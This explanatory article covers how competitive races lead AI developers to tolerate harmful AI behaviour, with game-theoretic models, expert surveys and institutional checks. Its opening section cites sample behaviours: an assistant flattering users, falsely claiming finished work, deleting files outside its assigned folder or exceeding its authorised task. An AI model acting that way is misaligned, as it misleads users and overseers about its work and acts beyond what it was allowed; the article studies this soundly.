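# How competitive pressure leads actors to tolerate harmful AI behaviour, and which institutional checks counter it

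## What it means to tolerate harmful AI behaviour for a competitive lead

Competitive pressure in artificial intelligence (AI) is the loss, relative to rivals, that an actor expects if it moves more slowly or releases a less attractive system. The actors are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and governments that want their own country's developers to lead. A common argument in AI governance is that this pressure leads both to tolerate systems they know behave badly, because fixing them would help rivals gain an advantage. If this argument is sound, it applies even when no one is reckless and all the companies would prefer to build safer systems.

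Harmful AI behaviour here means harmful conduct by the system itself, such as telling users what they want to hear, claiming to have finished work it never did, or deleting files outside the folder its user assigned. A person who has a well-functioning assistant write a fraudulent email is misusing it, which is a different problem. Identity checks on customers may help against such fraud, but they don't stop an assistant from flattering its users. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates misaligned systems, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment because the four need not share causes or safeguards.

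An actor tolerates harmful AI behaviour when it knows about the behaviour, could reduce it by giving up time, money, capability or users, and proceeds anyway. Reducing the behaviour might require another month of testing, or making a chatbot less flattering and so less enjoyable to use. Flattery was the fault in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Telling competition apart from other causes

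A developer tolerates a fault only if it knows about it, so plenty of bad behaviour reaches the public without anyone having tolerated it. Developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Tests before release also often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use.

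A developer that cannot fix a harmful behaviour looks similar from outside to one that tolerates it. Researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, so a developer may know of a fault and be unable to fix it. But it can usually still reduce the harm by withholding the model, cutting its permissions or offering it to fewer customers, though it has to give something up to do so. Not knowing how to fix a fault is therefore a weaker excuse than it seems.

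Some actors tolerate harmful behaviour for reasons other than competition. They know of the behaviour and could reduce it, but judge it acceptable whatever their rivals do.

Competition caused an actor to tolerate harmful behaviour if the actor would not have gone ahead at that time without a rival. This includes a company that would otherwise have repaired its model and released it three months later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the fullest early statement of the argument, uses much the same comparison, between a company that is certain to be first and one that has to race. Both face the same customers, courts and regulators. The company with a guaranteed lead invests in safety as far as these pressures make it worthwhile, while the racing company invests less because speed is worth more to it.

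Three invented cases illustrate the test. In the first, a company learns from its own trials that its coding assistant sometimes deletes files outside the user's project. The repair needs six weeks, and the managers had planned to take that time. Then they hear that a rival will launch in two weeks, so they launch in one week with the repair unfinished. Without the rival they would have waited, so competition caused them to tolerate the harmful behaviour.

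Another company runs a reading tutor that overpraises children's work. The company could tone down the praise in a few days, but it doesn't because its staff believe the praise is good for children. They may be wrong, but they would believe this even if the company had no competitors, so an agreement between competitors would not correct them.

A case is harder to classify when the company did not know about the harmful behaviour. Suppose a company's customer-service agent invents refund policies, and the company had dropped the trial that would have exposed the fault in order to gain ten days on a competitor. The company accepted a higher chance of releasing some fault to gain that time, even though it did not knowingly accept invented policies, so the test has to be applied to its decision to drop the trial. Askell and colleagues allow for this when they note that companies may fail to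 foresee the effects of low spending on safety, and so stop cooperating on safety without intending to.

Nobody can observe how an actor would have behaved without a rival, so the evidence has to come from internal records, launch dates that shift after a competitor's announcement, or controlled games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes one such game with human players, in which unsafe choices depended on the opponent's previous move and on which player was behind. Attitudes to risk alone would not explain this pattern.

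### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B have each built an assistant that sometimes exceeds its authorised task, and both know it. Each can fix the fault first or ship now. The market is worth 20 units. They get 10 each if they launch together, but if one launches while the other is still fixing, it gets 16 and the other gets 4. Fixing the fault costs a company 2 in staff and computing. Each assistant shipped unfixed costs its maker 3 in refunds and lost reputation, costs the other company 2 because customers come to distrust the whole industry, and does 6 units of harm to people outside both companies.

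| | B fixes first | B ships now |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixes first** | A 8, B 8; outsiders 0 | A 0, B 13; outsiders −6 |
| **A ships now** | A 13, B 0; outsiders −6 | A 5, B 5; outsiders −12 |

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to fix a harmful AI behaviour or ship with it. If B fixes it, A earns 8 by fixing and 13 by shipping. If B ships, A earns nothing by fixing and 5 by shipping. A therefore earns more by shipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both ship and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had fixed the behaviour.

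When both companies ship, the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. If only one company became careful, its earnings would fall from 5 to 0. The 6 units of harm to outsiders are an externality, an effect on people other than those who decide. Neither company's earnings include this harm, so it doesn't affect their choice.

Without B, A has the whole market. It earns 18 by fixing the fault and 17 by shipping with it, so it fixes the fault. All of A's toleration in the table is therefore due to competition. But if the fault had cost A only 1 unit, A would have shipped even as a monopolist, with the same damage to outsiders. Removing the rival therefore isolates the toleration that competition adds to any carelessness an actor would show without rivals.

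Companies repeatedly choose how much precaution to take. If one cuts its testing by a week, its rivals' expected ranking drops and they cut theirs too, which gives the first company a reason to cut again. This is a race to the bottom, in which each actor lowers its precautions because the others have lowered theirs. Askell and colleagues point out that it could continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

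They also give a general rule for when a company will hold to its precautions. Let *p* be the probability that it assigns to the rival being careful. Being careful pays if

*p* × (both careful) + (1 − *p*) × (careful alone) > *p* × (careless alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both careless).

With the figures above, the left side is 8*p* and the right side is 8*p* + 5, so no amount of trust is enough. If customers punished a company for rushing ahead of a careful rival, and its payoff fell from 13 to 7, care would become the better choice once *p* exceeded five-sixths. Both companies fixing would then be an equilibrium, as would both shipping, and the outcome would depend on what each expected the other to do. Askell and colleagues use the rule to identify five ways to make care more likely: more trust, a larger reward for joint care, a smaller loss for being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting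 a careful rival, and a worse outcome when everyone is careless.

Modelling competition as a single round probably makes the problem look harder than it is, because companies that compete repeatedly can reward care and retaliate against carelessness, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies are driven only by profit, which they do not find plausible but adopt as a kind of worst case.

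### The argument in four premises

Without the invented numbers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Being ahead brings gains that an actor loses by being behind.
2. Reducing the harmful behaviour carries a safety cost.
3. Part of the harm is delayed, uncertain or borne by others.
4. No actor can be sure that its rivals will bear the same cost.

Therefore each actor tolerates more harmful behaviour than all of them would choose together.

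Premise 1 is the one most open to doubt. In its favour, Askell and colleagues note that a first mover can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. But later entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and learn from its market, often under clearer regulation, and some studies of business history find that they do better on the whole. Askell and colleagues concede that AI may offer no first-mover advantage, and present their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. The premise can hold even if the race has no finishing line, because racing to stay ahead creates the same pressure as long as several companies are close together and none has an entrenched lead. The result in the table depends on this premise. If launching late lost a company no market share, it would earn more by fixing than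 by shipping, 8 against 7 when its rival fixed and 6 against 5 when its rival shipped.

Premise 2 is easier to accept. Testing and careful data selection take money and time, and a safer product may also do less, like a self-driving car with a lower top speed. Developers can recover some of the cost if customers pay more for safety, but customers can only do that if they can judge how safe a product is, and few buyers can judge the safety of a neural network.

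For premise 3, Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, where a biased score hurts the defendant and not the court that bought the software. Similarly, if a disaster causes losses greater than a company's assets, others bear the rest, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to build products on it. The provider may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. In the model, however, competition among the product companies generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. Competition can therefore raise safety where customers notice it and pay for it, so premise 3 has to be checked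 separately for each behaviour. The reverse of the premise also holds in theory, since profit-maximising companies find it easier to slow down together if they bear some of the losses to society (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

Premise 4 concerns what rivals can see and enforce. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping a safety agreement, and there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites, among the formal race models, Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Trust may not be enough either, because in the original table A would ship even if it were certain that B would fix. A commitment that ties their choices together would help A and B, because only the outcomes 8 and 5 would remain.

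Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The likeliest explanation, Askell and colleagues suggest, is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. The checks available for AI work on different premises:

- Voluntary restraint by one company challenges premise 1, since it can last only if customers, staff or investors do not desert the slower company.
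- Agreements between rivals target premise 4 by making each company's restraint depend on the others'.
- Outside inspection also targets premise 4, because it lets rivals verify what they would otherwise have to take on trust.
- Binding law targets premise 4 by imposing the same duties on every competitor, and its penalties shrink the gains in premise 1.
- Liability targets premise 3 by sending the bill for the harm back to the company that caused it. If A and B had to pay the 6 units that outsiders lose, fixing would be the better choice for each whatever the other did.
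- Agreements between states target premise 4 across borders, where no national law reaches.

None of these does much about premise 2. Cheaper repairs have to come mainly from technical research.

### How seriously experts take it

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, in which 272 experts could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own over three rounds between September and November 2025. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies and states race one another and become more likely to release unsafe systems as a result. Its mean severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that it would cause a catastrophe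 within five years if existing practices continued. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to 7%.

These are the beliefs of people with reason to worry. Experts rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so only 68 of the 272 rated this one, and the paper warns that risk specialists may be more alarmed and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Their written comments disagree about how hard the problem is to fix. One expects companies to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable", which is almost by definition toleration. Another thinks the industry could ease competitive pressure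 with a little coordination, such as through a jointly owned insurer whose members police one another.

Bengio and colleagues make the more guarded claim that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against faster ones, and that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Countries may face the same trade-off, particularly if they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. Bengio and colleagues class the problem as a market failure, because companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Several leading developers have still voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but they found only limited evidence on whether such measures work in the long term.

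## How a rival's presence lowers the safety each developer chooses

In the example of companies A and B, each could only fix the fault or ship with it. Real developers can choose how much precaution to take, and their choice may depend on how many rivals they have, how close those rivals are and how much they would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in *AI & Society* in 2016, models this choice. Later models of AI races build on it.

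### The model

In this model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so more safety lowers its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

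A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point in a contest where capabilities can differ by ten. If μ is 0.5, that team beats any rival that keeps full precautions, however capable the rival is.

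In the model, a team without rivals wins whatever it does, so it chooses complete safety. All the risk in the model therefore comes from competition. Each team takes that risk knowingly, so taking it counts as toleration.

### When no team knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all the teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same level of safety, *s*.

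Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, so it overtakes its top-scoring rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. Overtaking the rival raises the team's payoff from *s*(1 − *e*) to *s* (the chance that its own AI works), a gain of *se*. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore ε × *se*/μ.

The cut also has a price. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for no benefit. The expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

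*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

More rivals make the teams less careful because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous, while the gain from overtaking the leading rival stays the same. Greater enmity also makes teams less careful, by increasing that gain.

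When enmity *e* is 1 and μ is 2, two teams each choose a safety level *s* of 1, and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.4, which raises the risk to 60%. If enmity among the five then halves to 0.5, *s* rises to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%.

The teams themselves are worse off when they all cut safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's average payoff in the same model. With five teams at *e* = 1, the average payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all five kept to complete safety.

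### When teams know their own capability

A team that knows its own capability *x*, but not its rivals', can adjust its precautions to it. The calculation is the same as before, except that the team's chance of winning anyway is now (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all its rivals are weaker. A weak team would rarely have won, so it risks little by cutting corners. A strong team would probably have won, so it has more reason to protect its victory. The equilibrium is

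*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, this is simply *x*/2. A team with capability 0.5 chooses safety of 0.25, and one with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75. The more capable team still wins. On average the better of two teams has a capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%. In general, as long as μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the risk is

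1 − *n*μ / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

Above that point the most capable teams are completely safe, and the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / [(*n* + 1)μⁿ].

### When every team knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can win by going just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader must therefore lower its own safety until undercutting no longer pays:

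*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ/*e*.

When *e* is at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses safety of only 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. It wins the race, but only because it is reckless enough to discourage its rival.

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the gaps that could arise. When μ is at least as large as *e*, this gives

1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / [*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ].

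For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, this comes to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%. The table applies the formulas to two and five teams, also with μ = 2.

| Risk of disaster | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

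The direction in which these percentages move matters more than their values. They are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for a real race.

The least intuitive effect is that knowing more can lead a team to choose less safety. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's might be well ahead, in which case cutting safety would endanger a victory it already had. A weak team that knows its own capability can rule this out. If it also knows its rival's capability, it can tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race.

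Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% with public information, 78% with private information and 50% with no information.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. At *e* = 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises it from about 10% to 22%.

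Outside this exception, having fewer teams is safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge and reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and agreement on common aims. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a similar result from a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

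"Information" in the model means only information about capability. A team that learned its system was more dangerous than it had thought might well become more careful, but the model leaves this out because its teams already know exactly how risky each level of safety is. The model therefore doesn't imply that developers should know less about the dangers of their own systems. The distinction between information about capability and information about danger also matters for what outside inspectors reveal.

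### When luck decides part of the race

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this for a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 wins is

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

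They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 62% if *m* is 5 and more than 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public information does harm. Two states that learn each other's capability may find that they are far apart, which gives the laggard little reason to compete, or that they are close, which leads both to cut corners. The harm from close races outweighs the benefit of discouraging laggards only when decisiveness is high. In an example with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6.

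This happens because luck matters most to states that know they are equally capable. If a slight edge no longer settles the race, both can be much more careful. States that know only their own capability expect a larger gap, so a little more luck changes their choices less. The other half of the original result holds at every level of decisiveness. A state that does not know even its own capability never runs more risk than one that does.

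Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40, so accurate information might have prevented much of the build-up. Accurate information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the satellite Sputnik revealed a small Soviet lead and prompted the US government to hurry its own delayed satellite project.

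These cases make the mechanism more plausible but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one historical case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private), and they concede that the space race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races.

For AI, the result means the value of openness depends on how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. States that wrongly believe they are near the end may take risks that bring them little advantage.

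### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The original model has one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. But competing AI companies all release systems, any of which could do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions, for instance because both sides run risky tests during the race.

The race is more dangerous when safety depends on both sides' precautions. Each side's precautions slow it down just as much but provide only part of the safety, so it takes fewer of them. With two teams, no information, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the original model gives no risk. The formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a risk of 50% if winner and loser contribute equally to safety and the higher score always wins.

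### Whether safer technology lowers the risk

The original model also assumes that every increase in safety slows a team down. Suppose researchers find a way to halve the speed lost for each unit of safety. The equilibrium without information becomes *s* = 2μ/(*en*), and five teams at *e* = 1 and μ = 2 choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. In this model, reducing the speed lost to precautions always makes teams choose more safety, unless they were already completely safe. This supports the hope that technical research can weaken premise 2 by reducing that loss of speed.

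The hope looks less secure once actors can choose what to deploy and when. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race but also makes a disaster more likely. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology with no risk of disaster, so waiting has a benefit that it lacks in the original model.

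Making the most powerful version safer lowers the chance of disaster each time a state uses it, but also tempts states to use it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen something weaker. Stafford and colleagues call the second effect risk compensation.

In one example, enmity between two rival states is low and one is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states hold back at first, and they use only the weaker version even if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, they use the most powerful version only if they are level. Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they can from the start. An improvement that cut the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

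Further safety improvements do reduce the overall risk, because both states already use the most powerful version and cannot respond by becoming less cautious. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when the states are bitter rivals. Stafford and colleagues analyse the least dangerous equilibrium available, so the reversal does not depend on assuming that the states coordinate badly.

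Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from deploying partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in reliability might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remained. Similarly, a company might give a more reliable AI agent wider permissions and end up with as many accidents as before, or more. Stafford and colleagues suggest that in some cases researchers should wait to share a partial improvement until it has become a large one, though they do not conclude that safety research is harmful. Alternatively, researchers could work on making weaker versions safer so that states prefer those.

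In the original model, with public information and *s* = Δ/*e*, a narrower gap always means less safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. It can compete only by using the most advanced version of its technology, which it barely understands. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely. In one set of figures, the risk of disaster per attempt falls from 11% to 1%. A laggard too far behind to win prefers to wait, so it does not pose this danger.

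*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that unsafe choices depended partly on who was behind, which fits the idea that developers who fall behind become desperate. However, a laboratory game cannot show how a government or a large company would behave.

### How bad a disaster is compared with losing

A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0 in the original model, which may seem too mild for an event that could kill the people who caused it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) instead gives each player a separate disaster cost. Adding such a cost, *d*, to the original model changes only one side of the calculation. A careless victory now loses a team 1 + *d* instead of 1, and the equilibrium without information becomes

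*s* = μ(1 + *d*)/(*en*).

With five teams at *e* = 1 and μ = 2, lowering the utility of a disaster from 0 to −1 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%, as halving enmity did. The zero in the original model is therefore only a choice of scale. The result depends on how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster, so a team that fears disasters more is equivalent to one with less enmity.

Enmity is therefore the figure most worth debating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, governments that race are acting on too high a value of *e*.

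*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies this reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, rather than choosing a level of safety, and the model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest whatever the other does, but if neither fears it enough, both race.

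Between these extremes, Roussel and colleagues find two other cases. In one, each state would pause if it could trust the other to do so, and mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In the other, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and already expects to win, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. They argue that fear of losing control is growing, but accept that the room for a pause currently looks limited. Their result depends on what governments believe about the danger, so a real risk would not restrain governments that dismiss it.

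### When developers can respond to one another

Each team in the original model chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that a gradual race to the bottom would end at the same level. But a team that can observe its rivals and adjust its safety level may also respond to their restraint.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Each advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each company prefers to stop if the other will stop too. If they see each other's decisions immediately, the race cannot continue past a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

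If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection does not always help, because when the companies are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, it can give each a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. With even faster detection, that reason disappears.

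Information therefore has a different effect here than in the original model. A developer has a reason to cut its precautions when it knows a rival is almost level, but learning promptly that a rival has stopped can give it a reason to stop as well.

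## When racing leaves every competitor worse off

Companies may copy whichever competitors are doing well instead of working out the best level of precaution for themselves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between companies that behave this way. In the model, companies would all earn more if they were all careful once the risk from careless development is high enough, but careful development spreads only when that risk is much higher. Between these two levels, racing leaves every company poorer, even though each bears only the risk it creates itself.

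### The model

Two companies need *W* steps to dominate some field of AI, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. If they finish together, they split it. In each round, a company develops either safely or unsafely. A safe company completes one step and pays a cost *c* for its precautions. An unsafe company takes no precautions and moves *s* times as fast, where *s* is more than 1, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. The companies also sell products along the way, sharing a market worth *b* in each round in proportion to their speed.

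A company that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Others may also discover its unsafe work in any round, and it then earns nothing from that round's sales.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 companies that race in pairs. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. From time to time, one company compares its average payoff per round with another's. The more the other company earns, the more likely the first is to adopt the other's strategy.

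### Two thresholds in a short race

A race counts as short if the prize per step is worth far more than a round's sales. In one example, a prize of 10,000 over 100 steps is worth 100 per step, while the market is worth only 4 per round, so sales and the cost of precautions hardly affect the result. The table leaves them out and shows what a company earns per round against each kind of rival, with *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.6.

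| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company safe** | *B*/(2*W*) = 50 | 0 |
| **Company unsafe** | (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* = 60 | (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*) = 30 |

Two safe companies split the prize, and so do two unsafe ones. The unsafe pair finish *s* times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Companies therefore earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

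*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 0.33.

Safe development does not necessarily spread above that point, because a company that imitates others looks at who is earning more now and not at what everyone could earn together. Suppose half the companies are safe and half are unsafe. Each company then meets both types equally often, so its success depends on the sum of its row in the table. A safe company's row adds up to *B*/(2*W*). An unsafe company's row adds up to

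(1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)) = (1 − *p*) × 3*sB*/(2*W*).

The safe company's total is larger when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 at *s* = 1.5. Above this threshold, a single safe company is more likely to convert a population of unsafe ones than a single unsafe company is to convert a population of safe ones. The factor of 3 arises because an unsafe company wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe company wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

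The table's safe row adds up to 50 and its unsafe row to 90. Unsafe development therefore spreads until every company earns 30, although each would have earned 50 if all had stayed safe. Conditionally safe companies do no better in a short race, because one safe round is enough to lose the prize to an unsafe rival.

### Why regulation helps only in the middle

The two thresholds create three zones. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone. Setbacks are so likely there that safe development spreads by itself, and a rule requiring it would change little. The range below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where companies develop unsafely and earn more by doing so. If a rule required safety, they would lose more from the delay than they would gain by avoiding setbacks.

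In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, all the companies would gain from safe development, but imitation leads them away from it, so a rule could make them richer. The rule would have to affect the prize. In the model, a company whose unsafe work is discovered loses only sales, so the chance of discovery does not appear in either threshold for a short race.

The dilemma zone contains two problems that call for different remedies. At *p* = 0.6, a company with a safe rival gains by becoming unsafe, earning 60 instead of 50. At *p* = 0.75, the same switch would cut its earnings from 50 to 37.5, but it would still choose to be unsafe if it expected its rival to be, because it would otherwise earn nothing. With the payoffs in the table, the dividing line is 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67. Above that line, a credible assurance that rivals will be safe could be enough. Below it, companies would break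 an agreement to be safe unless their payoffs also changed.

More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With *N* companies in each race, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With five companies and *s* = 1.5, the zone extends from 0.33 to 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe company, which then wins the race.

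The innovation zone depends on how the model accounts for time. Han and colleagues compare earnings per round, so companies do better by finishing sooner even if they all finish sooner together. If companies cared only about the size of the prize and not when they received it, all-safe development would be better for them at any risk above zero. A regulator who wanted to use the zones would therefore need to know *p*, *s* and how much everyone gains from earlier AI.

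### When the prize is a long way off

The result changes if the prize is so distant that companies earn most of their income from sales. In Han and colleagues' example, the race takes a million steps, so the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, while the market is still worth 4 per round.

With *c* = 1 and no chance of being found out, two safe companies earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe companies earn 2 each before setbacks, so both earn more by developing safely only when *p* is above 0.5. But conditionally safe development spreads once *p* is above 0.25, because a company that retaliates gives an unsafe rival no lasting advantage. Between 0.25 and 0.5, companies are therefore more careful than is good for their own earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range.

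This conclusion rests partly on the doubtful assumption that a conditionally safe company runs no risk of a setback when its rival is unsafe. In a long race, such a company is itself unsafe in nearly every round. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its strategy would spread only when *p* was above 0.5, which is exactly where safety starts to make everyone better off, so companies would no longer be too careful.

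The conclusion is better supported if unsafe companies often get caught. A safe company takes the whole market whenever its rival's unsafe work is discovered. If the chance of discovery is 50% in each round, always-safe development spreads at every value of *p*, although companies would earn more if they were all unsafe when *p* is below 0.33.

Companies that already earn a lot from their products may be closer to the long race than to the short one. They could still be in a short race if they believed the first company to build much more powerful AI would win nearly everything.

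### Who bears the harm

In the basic model, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. This makes the dilemma zone more striking, because it appears even without premise 3 of the general argument, that others bear part of the harm. But it also limits "too careful" in this model to meaning too careful for the companies' own profits.

Han and colleagues extend the model so that when an unsafe company has a disaster, its safe rival also loses some or all of its earnings. In a short race, this changes neither threshold, because a safe company with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost no other earnings to lose.

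In a long race, a safe company has sales to lose, so safety becomes less rewarding and unsafe development spreads further. If the safe company loses everything and nobody discovers unsafe work, the threshold for conditionally safe development rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because average earnings rise.

The extension omits the harm that two unsafe companies do to each other. If either company's disaster would ruin both, and the two risks were independent, a pair of unsafe companies would keep their earnings with probability (1 − *p*)². At *s* = 1.5, the thresholds for a short race would fall from 0.33 and 0.78 to about 0.18 and 0.71, so the dilemma zone would be wider and start at a lower risk.

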